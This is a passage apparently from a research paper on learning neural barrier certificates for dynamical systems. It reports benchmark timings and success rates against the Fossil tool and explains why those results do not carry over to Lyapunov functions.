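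On 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, the method succeeded in all ten runs on each. It was faster than Fossil on nine benchmarks. On a linear system with eight state variables, it took 1.0 seconds on average, while Fossil took 47.7. Fossil was faster on the other four, including one with an exponential term in the dynamics, where Fossil took 0.1 seconds and the method took 19. The results depended heavily on the choice of network. On a linear system with four state variables, a single linear layer succeeded in every run in about a second. Networks with one or two nonlinear layers took between 47 and 440 seconds on average and succeeded in 30% to 90% of runs, depending on how finely the software split the states. The single linear layer never succeeded on the system with the exponential term.

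These timings don't carry over directly to Lyapunov functions. A barrier certificate must decrease only where B = 0, which is usually a surface that can lie well away from the equilibrium. A Lyapunov function must decrease throughout a region, so with d state variables the cells must fill d dimensions instead of d − 1. The margin of decrease also vanishes at the equilibrium, so the loss could reach zero only if training left out a neighbourhood of that point, which a local proof would then have to cover.
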